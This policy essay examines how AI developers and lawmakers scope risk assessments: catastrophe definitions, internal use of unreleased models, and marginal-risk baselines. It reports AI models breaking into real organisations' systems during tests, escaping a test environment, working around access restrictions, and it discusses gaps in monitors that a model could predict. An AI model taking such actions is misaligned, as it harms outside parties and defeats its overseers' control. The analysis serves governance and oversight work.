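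Anthropic does count cyberattacks in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it maintains to comply with SB 53. The framework also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed four risk categories for future legislation, including offensive cyber operations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, calls it odd to leave cyber out of the core threat models. Mowshowitz understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks that in practice a developer has to deal with the threat.

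The two Anthropic documents also use the word "catastrophic" differently. In the scaling policy, it refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. In the compliance framework, it includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in financial damage. Anthropic's "low" rating for catastrophic risk under its scaling policy therefore does not imply that the company thinks an accident with 60 deaths is unlikely.

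Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the company's criteria for choosing threats. Anthropic looks for damage that is both large and likely, and for cases where AI clearly adds to what other technologies already make possible. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. It favours threats that give little early warning, because prevention matters more for those. Cyberattacks may rank low on the historical criterion, since they have been common for decades without destabilising the world, but a model that finds and exploits software flaws by itself is a plausible reason to expect that to change.

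Anthropic's list includes sabotage even though the act might hurt nobody directly. The company is concerned with sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a later global catastrophe by half or more. If the catastrophe has probability p and would do damage D, raising the probability to 1.5p adds 0.5pD to the expected harm, which is half of what it was before the sabotage. A falsified safety test can therefore matter nearly as much as a weapon if people rely on it when they deploy a dangerous system.

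### How California defines catastrophic risk

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. These are the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise "from a single incident", and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

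- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes three kinds of risk. Information from a model does not count if it is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than another such model. The statute also does not count lawful federal government activity, or harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

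The law treats human involvement differently for weapons and cyberattacks. A case in which a person makes a nerve agent with expert-level help from a model can still fall within the definition. But if a criminal closely directs a model through an attack on a hospital network, the attack has human supervision and does not meet the second condition, however much damage it does. It would count only if the model had also evaded someone's control. An assessor who relied on the statutory definition alone to judge cyber risk would therefore leave out much of the harm that skilled criminals could do with a model's help.

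The casualty threshold fell while the bill was going through the California legislature. It was more than 100 people in an earlier State Assembly analysis and more than 50 in the Assembly's September 2025 analysis. An accident that killed 75 people would therefore meet the enacted definition but not the earlier one.

The definition determines what large developers have to write about and report, but it does not ban the release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Their safety frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, and they must summarise their assessments of those risks when they deploy a new frontier model. If a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, the developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A developer has none of these duties for a harm outside the definition, unless another part of the law covers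 it.

### The same loss in one incident or in many

In an invented case, a model steals $1.2 billion without human supervision. In one version, it breaks into a payment system and takes all the money in a single attack. This is theft in one incident with a loss above $1 billion, so the risk falls inside the definition. In the other version, criminals set up the model to run small frauds unattended, and over a year it tricks 600,000 people out of $2,000 each. The total is again $1.2 billion, but if each fraud counts as a separate incident, each loss is only $2,000 and the whole series falls outside the definition.

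The number of incidents can matter as much as the total number of deaths, because the statute requires more than 50 deaths in a single incident. Suppose a model causes 600 deaths, spread as evenly as possible. Across eleven incidents, each has 54 or 55 deaths and meets the threshold, but across twelve, each has exactly 50 and falls one death short.

These results depend on the meaning of "a single incident", which the statute's list of definitions does not explain. A court might treat a year of frauds by one group, using one model and one method, as a single incident. That would be harder to argue if thousands of unconnected criminals had each used the model separately.

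The limits in the previous section applied to total harm. If a limit applies to each incident separately, no number of small harms can make the model fail. Under a comparison rule, $1.2 billion lost in small thefts counts against release as much as $1.2 billion lost in one attack, unless the assessor gives concentrated losses more weight. There may be good reasons to do so. A $2,000 loss is painful but most people survive it, while the failure of a payment system could stop wages and food deliveries for people who were never robbed. These further effects are a reason to give the single attack more weight, but hardly a reason to ignore the small thefts.

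The single-incident wording probably makes the law easier to apply. A developer can report an explosion or a large theft within 15 days of discovering it, and investigators can examine the model's role. It is much harder to date a catastrophe that builds up from a million small frauds.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the missing cyber threshold

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to make generally available. The card describes a large jump in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. With little human steering, the model found previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in major operating systems and web browsers, and in many cases turned them into working attacks.

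Anthropic tested whether its models could turn crashes in an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's defences removed, into attacks that could read a secret file and copy it elsewhere. Each model had five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash. In earlier work with Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced only two working attacks in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most exploitable flaws. Almost all its successes used the same two flaws, so Anthropic repeated the test without them, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Outside testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulation of industrial control systems, and it could not find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

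Anthropic nevertheless concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Its verdicts followed the four threats in the scaling policy:

| Threat | Verdict for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Misaligned models | very low, but higher than for earlier models |
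| Automated research | threshold not crossed, with less confidence than for any earlier model |

Anthropic had restricted access to the model, but it judged that the risk from new weapons, at least, would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It attributes the decision largely to the model's cyber capabilities, which could help defenders repair software and attackers break into it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. It monitored these vetted partners for possible misuse but did not block it automatically, because defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers. It planned to block the most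 dangerous requests in later models for general release.

Counting cyberattacks therefore changed what Anthropic did with the model, but not its verdict on catastrophic risk. If the company had considered only the threats in its policy, it would have found no reason in the assessment to withhold Mythos Preview, though it might have had other reasons, such as commercial ones. Once it counted harm from attackers, general release looked worse than letting defenders use the model first.

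The policy leaves room for such decisions. It describes catastrophic risks as only part of what Anthropic considers important, and says the company may hold back a model in circumstances the policy does not list. But no published threshold applies to a decision made outside the policy, so outsiders could not have worked out in advance how capable a model had to be before Anthropic would restrict it, or what safeguards would be enough to lift the restriction. OpenAI does have a cyber threshold, and its conclusion that Astra needed stronger safeguards followed from it.

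Anthropic later released one model in two versions with different safeguards. According to a blog post about the cybersecurity content of the company's August assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 generally, with filters that block a wider range of requests, and limited Mythos 5 to invited users. The assessment still had no cyber threat model. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an online explanation of the assessment, lists its three threat models as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

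### METR's review of a "very low" verdict

Assessors can list a threat and still examine only part of it. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from automated research to be "very low". The most capable model the report covered was Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the reasoning. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, reasoning that it understands AI research best. It argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and concluded that the risk from automated research in any field was very low.

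Opus 4.6 had already scored near the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the surrounding software, the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1 per cent would have had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45 per cent, so even 16 such answers could not show that the probability was very low.

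Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that one participant had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic was expected to correct this, and METR removed the objection from its updated review.

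METR also criticised the wording. The survey's title named the safety level that the survey was meant to help rule out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Staff may have taken this as a hint about the expected answer. METR was also sceptical because its own trials with software developers had led it to doubt that people accurately judge how AI affects their work. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for a chance below 1 per cent.

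METR also objected to the boundary of the argument, which better survey answers would not have resolved. Anthropic had asked whether AI could do all of the research, but AI might speed up progress dramatically before it reaches that point. In METR's example, AI systems write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results, while humans choose the overall direction. Research would not be fully automated, but progress could become fast enough to cause the harms that Anthropic fears. Anthropic's description of the threat covers systems that "dramatically accelerate" research as well as those that fully automate it, but the February argument addressed only full automation.

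The July 2026 policy states the two routes separately. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI capabilities advance at twice the normal rate, probably because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if effective scale (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year.

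METR still agreed with the verdict on Opus 4.6. By the time of its review, METR had its own test results for the model, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic without this outside evidence. Adding partial automation to the assessment therefore weakened Anthropic's argument but did not change the verdict.

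The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR says Anthropic made no redactions, and Anthropic allowed the review to be published even though it found the evidence inadequate. METR wants to limit Anthropic's control over the publication of future reviews to removing sensitive information.

### Harms that build up without an incident

Some critics think adding more entries to these lists would miss a deeper problem. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that people usually sort the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone intends harm, and accidents, where a system does something its designers did not intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm and the person or machine that took it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a *structural* perspective, which considers how a technology changes the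 situation in which people make decisions.

Their examples include nuclear deterrence. A country is less likely to attack a nuclear power if it expects retaliation. If AI made it much easier to locate the submarines and mobile launchers that would retaliate, each side in a crisis might fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to use them first. This danger can rise even when the AI works as designed and nobody misuses it, so a developer that tests a model for accidents and misuse could find nothing wrong.

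*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that could occur even if no AI system tried to seize power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives people some influence even where they have no formal rights. If AI takes over more of this work because it is cheaper or better, that influence shrinks.

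Formal rights may not make up for the loss. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less financial reason to keep its citizens prosperous. Changes in one area can also weaken people's position in another. For example, wealthy companies that employ few people may use their money to influence the laws meant to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human control over the future, which they regard as an existential catastrophe. This process need not involve any incident with more than 50 deaths.

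One objection is that people would notice and respond, perhaps with advice from AI systems that served them well. Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing may not be enough, because any company or country that kept humans in important roles could lose to competitors that did not. How strong that pressure would be is an empirical question that testing a model before release cannot answer.

The lists include some structural harm. Anthropic includes automated research partly because it could disrupt the balance of power within and between nations, even if humans stayed in control of the AI. Signatories to the EU Code must consider risks to society as a whole. SB 53, by contrast, excludes gradual harm because it requires a single incident.

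A gradual harm would also have to meet the reversal condition to change the verdict on a release. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about the effect of many companies' AI systems over years. One developer might accept its whole argument and still find that withholding one model would make almost no difference. The omitted harm would be enormous, but nearly the same whether or not the developer released the model. Gradual harm is more likely to affect the verdict when the decision concerns a series of models, an industry-wide rule, or a release that clearly speeds up the replacement of human workers.

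### The case for a narrow list

Like the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic defends its short list by arguing that studying a few threats closely is better than looking at many superficially. It adds that the resulting safeguards often help against other threats too. The argument is most convincing when developers can test for a threat. To assess Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic asked biology PhDs to use the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and had experts judge whether the plans were feasible. All of the plans had critical flaws. The company could compare this result with its threshold, and a worse result would have called for stronger filters and tighter access.

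There is no comparable test for whether a model will weaken citizens' influence over their government in fifteen years. Even if there were, no filter on the model would prevent that harm. Taxation, labour law or international agreements might, but governments decide those. A safety team that had to rule on such questions before every release would probably either guess or write boilerplate.

This is a good reason to keep gradual harms out of a capability threshold, but it does not show that those harms are small. A company can also study a harm without making release depend on the results. Anthropic does this with its Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI across the labour market, and with research on political bias, self-harm and cyberattacks. This research can inform governments, but nothing in the scaling policy connects a bad finding in the Economic Index to a decision about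 a model.

A list may also shape what its users consider a risk. Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic's definitions encourage people to treat the chosen threats as the ones that matter rather than as examples. The company's February description of sabotage included models that make "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, but according to Mowshowitz, the August version excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Mowshowitz objects that this leaves out much of what went wrong at OpenAI before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Mowshowitz's view, most of the damage at OpenAI, including corruption of its training process, was incidental to what the AI was trying to do. The example suggests that a narrow list can also miss immediate, concrete harms.

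### Which frameworks weigh benefits?

Of the five documents, only Anthropic's policy requires a risk-benefit determination. OpenAI's condition for deploying a model with High capability concerns only safeguards and the remaining risk. Google DeepMind requires an adequate safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level, and signatories to the EU Code must show that the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. The California Legislature mentions benefits such as medical advances and wildfire prevention in the opening findings of SB 53, but its definition of catastrophic risk does not include benefits.

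In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It gave separate verdicts on marginal and absolute risk, and added a caveat about its effect on the pace of the industry. Most of the benefits it described come from having a leading AI company that behaves as Anthropic does. Such a company could put extra effort into uses such as medical research, develop safety practices that other companies might copy, and speak to governments with more authority. Its examples included discounts of 70 to 75 per cent for non-profits, and tools for searching scientific literature and data that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days.

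The company drew a wider boundary around these benefits than around the harms. It counted discounts for charities and advice to governments in favour of going ahead. It counted four catastrophic threats and the caveat about pace against going ahead, but not fraud, lost jobs or ordinary cyberattacks. To use invented numbers, if the benefits are worth 10 and the four threats have an expected harm of 2, the net gain is 8. If the company's activities also cause lesser harms worth 9, the result is a net loss of 1. A company can leave out lesser harms when it checks whether a catastrophic risk is below a limit, but if it counts lesser benefits to claim a net gain for society, it needs to count lesser harms too.

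Anthropic acknowledged that its account of the benefits was brief and said it might need more detail if the risks rose. The company has since raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment, from "very low" to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

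## Does use inside the company count as deployment?

The August 2026 assessment in which Anthropic raised its estimate covered a model that no customer could use. An assessor who waited for a public release would have missed it. Before a release, and sometimes without one, a company's staff may use a new model to write the company's software and produce training data for other models, and may test it with internet access. All of these uses can cause harm that an assessment at release would come too late to prevent.

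This is true even when the release assessment is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using a new model internally brings benefits of 3 and expected harm of 5, and that releasing it afterwards adds benefits of 3 and expected harm of 2.

| Plan | Benefits | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve the model after training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use it internally only | 3 | 5 | −2 |
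| Use it internally, then release it | 6 | 7 | −1 |

An assessor who starts work shortly before release compares releasing the model with keeping it for internal use, and recommends release because it scores −1 while internal use scores −2. The harm from internal use is the same under both plans, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Shelving the model would have been the best plan, but nobody considered it while it was still possible.

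A release trigger misses more of the risk for some threats than for others. Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon needs access to it, so that danger grows mainly with release or theft. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage to come mostly from AI systems that major AI companies use extensively, because these systems could tamper with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their safety. In its August assessment, Anthropic argued that customers' use of a misaligned model was less likely to lead to catastrophe than use inside the company.

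### What triggers an assessment at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Risk Reports cover some models that the company has not released. Anthropic decides which internal models are risky enough to include, but it must include any model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

The policy also requires some separate analyses between Risk Reports. Anthropic must publish one when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from when it determines that the model is riskier, not from when staff begin using it. If staff started using a model on 1 March and Anthropic made that determination on 10 April, the analysis would be due on 10 May, ten weeks after first use. If Anthropic never made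 the determination, no analysis would be due. The rule for internal models also mentions only misalignment and automated research, while the rule for public deployment adds chemical and biological weapons.

Each Risk Report describes Anthropic's models and activities as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this rule in July so that staff could be thorough without having to work in last-minute changes. The report it published on 14 August had a coverage date of 15 July, the full 30 days earlier. Claude Opus 5 came out after the coverage date, so the report did not have to cover it.

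A strict cut-off might have changed the verdict. The policy lets Anthropic include information from after the cut-off without committing it to include everything, and some of that later information mattered in August. On 30 July the company disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in early August that Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations during a test with its safeguards removed.

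In the system card for two later models, Anthropic said it had raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent disclosures of this kind. Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that its other arguments "likely still support" a "very low" rating. If Anthropic had ignored everything it learned after 15 July, it would probably have kept the rating at "very low".

### Internal use in Californian and European law

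California's SB 53 covers internal use but requires little public disclosure about it. A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The company must publish a report on a particular model only when it deploys that model. A large developer's published framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company.

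The developer then sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. These duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so models trained with less are exempt, however the company uses them.

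The EU's AI Act (2024) ties a developer's duties for a general-purpose model to "placing on the market", which means first supplying the model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before that point. Under one of its recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether using a model to write the code for a public chatbot counts as essential.

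Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice also agree to run lighter evaluations at chosen points in a model's development, for example when training reaches a certain amount of computing power or when more people gain access. They must complete a full risk assessment and report to the EU's AI Office by the time they place the model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop and evaluate other models. The AI Office may therefore learn about internal use months after it happens, and a company does not have to file such a report for a model it never places on the market.

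### Model 2

The unreleased model that Anthropic's staff were using heavily appears in the August assessment as "Model 2". It was somewhat more capable overall than Mythos 5, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

The largest difference was on CoBench, a test built from 449 problems that had come up in Anthropic's research and that people had solved. The model has to find the root cause of each problem. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably. The company estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent.

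| Model | Who could use it | CoBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | selected organisations | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | invited users | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | Anthropic only | 62.8% |

An assessment limited to released models would have ended with Mythos 5. Its readers would have seen the score fall from 54.8 to 50.3 per cent and might have concluded that progress towards automating Anthropic's research had stalled. But the company was already relying on an unreleased model that scored 62.8 per cent.

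Model 2's lead was smaller on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. It scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. Mowshowitz equates this with about a month of progress, but he suspects the score understates the model's ability because Anthropic may not have bothered to give an internal tool a full range of general skills.

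Leaving out Model 2 would probably not have changed the verdicts. Anthropic concluded that even this model could not replace its researchers. 吕 reports that Anthropic also judged that AI had noticeably sped up its research but had not doubled the overall pace. The rise in the misalignment rating came from the security incidents. But an assessment of released models only would have left out a reason for doubt. Axios quotes Anthropic as less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

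Anthropic also reviewed Model 2 before staff began using it widely. Mowshowitz describes this review as short and made up mostly of discussions among the main people responsible. Most or all of the test results available at that stage come from versions saved earlier in training. As a precaution, Anthropic first tried the model in parts of the company with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes the review but suggests that if internal use is the greatest danger, the main review should happen before that use becomes widespread. But a cautious trial inside the company is one of the better sources of evidence about how a model behaves.

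### Outside effects without a release

A model can affect outsiders while only its developer is using it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one of the models that broke into real systems in the July incidents was an internal research model. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the break-ins in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, which it began after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems.

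In October, Anthropic disclosed a milder and more varied set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

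Such risks come from how a developer uses a model, and they can arise with released models as well as secret ones. A release assessment that focused on what customers might do could miss them, so an assessment of internal use has to cover both released and secret models.

A discovery can also affect outsiders. Suppose researchers testing an unreleased model find a mathematical weakness in an encryption method that banks and websites rely on. They tell the government, withhold the details and never release the model. The discovery still affects everyone who relies on the encryption, because defenders can now replace the method, and a thief who copied the researchers' notes could attack it.

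Such a discovery could do more good than harm if defenders replace the method before attackers find the same flaw. An assessment that covers only release can miss such benefits as easily as harms. The discovery would have little effect on the release decision because it has already happened, although releasing the model might help other people repeat it. It matters more for earlier decisions, such as whether to run the tests, who may see the results and how to protect them.

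### The case for a narrower trigger

Developers have practical reasons not to assess every internal model. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. The August report was 186 pages long, and work on that scale for every experiment would leave specialists little time for anything else. Anthropic's policy once called for comprehensive testing after every three months of improvements to a trained model. In October 2024 the company changed this to six months, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than more comprehensively, and had kept them from improving their methods.

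This argument works against a rule that requires a full assessment of every new model, but it is weaker against a rule based on what the company does with the model, such as giving it to hundreds of staff or letting it work unattended. Most exploratory versions would never trigger such a rule. Model 1, the other unreleased model in the August report, resembled existing models, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely even internally. The policy also lets Anthropic analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

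Another argument is that a company can supervise its staff more closely than the public. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required intensive attempts to break a model's safeguards before general release, but only access controls and monitoring for internal use. But the monitoring has gaps. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of two automated monitors. One checks the models' responses in the most common agent tools, but not the requests. The other checks both, but covers only a quarter of the potentially consequential actions in the most common coding tools. After further filtering, staff read about 50 records a week. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps.

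A more basic failure involved outside contractors, who were neither staff nor customers. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with them while its bioweapon filters were off. According to 吕, this affected about 50,000 contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and logging, and without logs, normal monitoring did not reveal the fault for almost a year. A later review found no evidence of misuse. Under SB 53, giving contractors a model mainly so that they can help develop it does not count as deployment, regardless of how many contractors there are.

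Confidentiality is harder to deal with. A detailed account of an unreleased model can show rivals what is possible and help thieves choose what to steal. Anthropic may redact its public reports to protect trade secrets, privacy and public safety, or to comply with the law. Since July it has promised the complete version to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. But companies sometimes gain from disclosure. 吕 interprets the news of a stronger unreleased model, which came shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, as a signal to investors that the company was still at the frontier.

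A company can also assess a model without publishing everything it finds. California's confidential summaries and outside review both rely on this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally. The assessment covered a four-week period instead of a particular release. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

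Such reviews still depend heavily on the company's cooperation. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August assessment, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. They expect different terms for future reviews.

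## What is the model's risk compared with?

Even if a company counts every relevant harm and every internal use, its verdict may depend on whether it reports absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk the model poses, and marginal risk is only what the model adds to a stated baseline. If a free online model already gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus, another model with the same ability may pose a high absolute risk but very little marginal risk.

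Such comparisons are older than AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), mentions a principle of European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

In AI policy, the idea owes much to Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who applied it to models with published weights in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Critics were warning that such models could help people make bioweapons or run scams, and the researchers asked how much of that help people could already get elsewhere. They proposed that an analyst should first describe the threat, the existing defences and the risk without open models, then present evidence of what open models add. The analyst should also consider how easily society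 could defend against the added risk, and state any assumptions. For many kinds of misuse, the researchers found too little research to say how large the marginal risk was.

Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. Researchers can give one group of volunteers a model and another group only a search engine, then compare the plans the two groups produce. They can't run a similar experiment to measure the total probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

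### Choosing a baseline

An assessor can compare a new model with a world without modern AI, with the models of a past year, with the developer's own last model, or with the best model a rival now offers. In an invented example, biological attacks cause an expected 10 units of harm a year without AI, and 12 with the models of 2023. A developer then makes five releases, each slightly more useful to attackers than the last. The developer's policy allows a release to add at most 2 units.

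| Release | Total expected harm | Added to previous model | Added to 2023 models | Added to a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 1.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 19.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

All five releases pass if the developer compares each one with the previous model. Only the first passes if they are compared with the 2023 models, and none pass if they are compared with a world without AI. By the fifth release, the total is almost double what it was without AI. A developer that went straight from the 2023 models to the fifth release would add 7.5 units and fail under every baseline in the table, but it can reach the same total in smaller steps and pass each time if it compares each release with the previous model.

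Comparing each release with a rival's model can make the steps look even smaller. Suppose a rival has already published a model as useful to attackers as release 4, and attackers can switch to it freely. Releases 1 to 4 then add nothing, and release 5 adds 1.5.

Jide Alaga and Michael Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reduce the choice to two kinds of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which one applied. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, as noted in the table, each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers name their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk,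 and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

A fixed baseline has problems too. The Frontier Model Forum points out that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a developer holding to an old standard could fall behind less careful rivals. It doubts that companies could keep to such a standard without industry-wide rules.

Some companies use both kinds. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for biological help to decide whether a model counts as dangerous, but another clause in the same framework lets it take rivals into account when it sets safeguards. In Anthropic's July 2026 policy, a footnote to the threshold for new weapons says that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a model that has crossed the threshold can't drop back below it just because rivals catch up.

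### When a rival's model belongs in the comparison

Under a comparison rule, harm that happens whether or not the company releases its model cancels out. The correct baseline is therefore the world in which the company does not release the model, including any models rivals have already released. Comparing the release with a world without AI would blame the company for harm it could not prevent by withholding its model.

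But people want risk assessments to inform more than a single company's choice. A government may want to know whether the total risk is tolerable, which a small marginal figure can't show. The comparison also assumes that rivals' models won't change. Although published weights are permanent, a rival that runs its model on its own servers can improve its filters next month or withdraw the model.

OpenAI made this comparison before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) examined how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. Even in this worst case, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both fields. It might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially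 advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the models.

The comparison with existing open models probably did not decide the verdict. Since gpt-oss was weaker than a model already below the High threshold, OpenAI could have approved the release under its capability rule alone. The comparison would have mattered much more if gpt-oss had crossed the threshold and OpenAI had argued that equally dangerous weights were already public. After its release, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for the next developer of an open model.

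### The clauses about rivals

Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | What it compares with its own model | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | a developer that passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | weaker required safeguards |
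| OpenAI | a developer whose model reaches High or Critical without comparable safeguards | adjusted safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | public models with similar capabilities and weaker security | a different security level |
| Meta | a world without this particular model | no "critical" rating |
| Microsoft | available tools and information, including open-weight models | a lower capability rating |
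| Amazon | public research and existing tools, such as internet search | threshold not reached |

Amazon's clause is the least explicit, since it does not mention AI models, though "existing tools" could include them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used the comparison to relax protections for a model with dangerous capabilities. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon used it at an earlier step, to decide whether a model was dangerous enough to need protections. At those three companies, a rival's release could keep a model below the threshold, so the company would have no safeguard to lower and nothing to announce.

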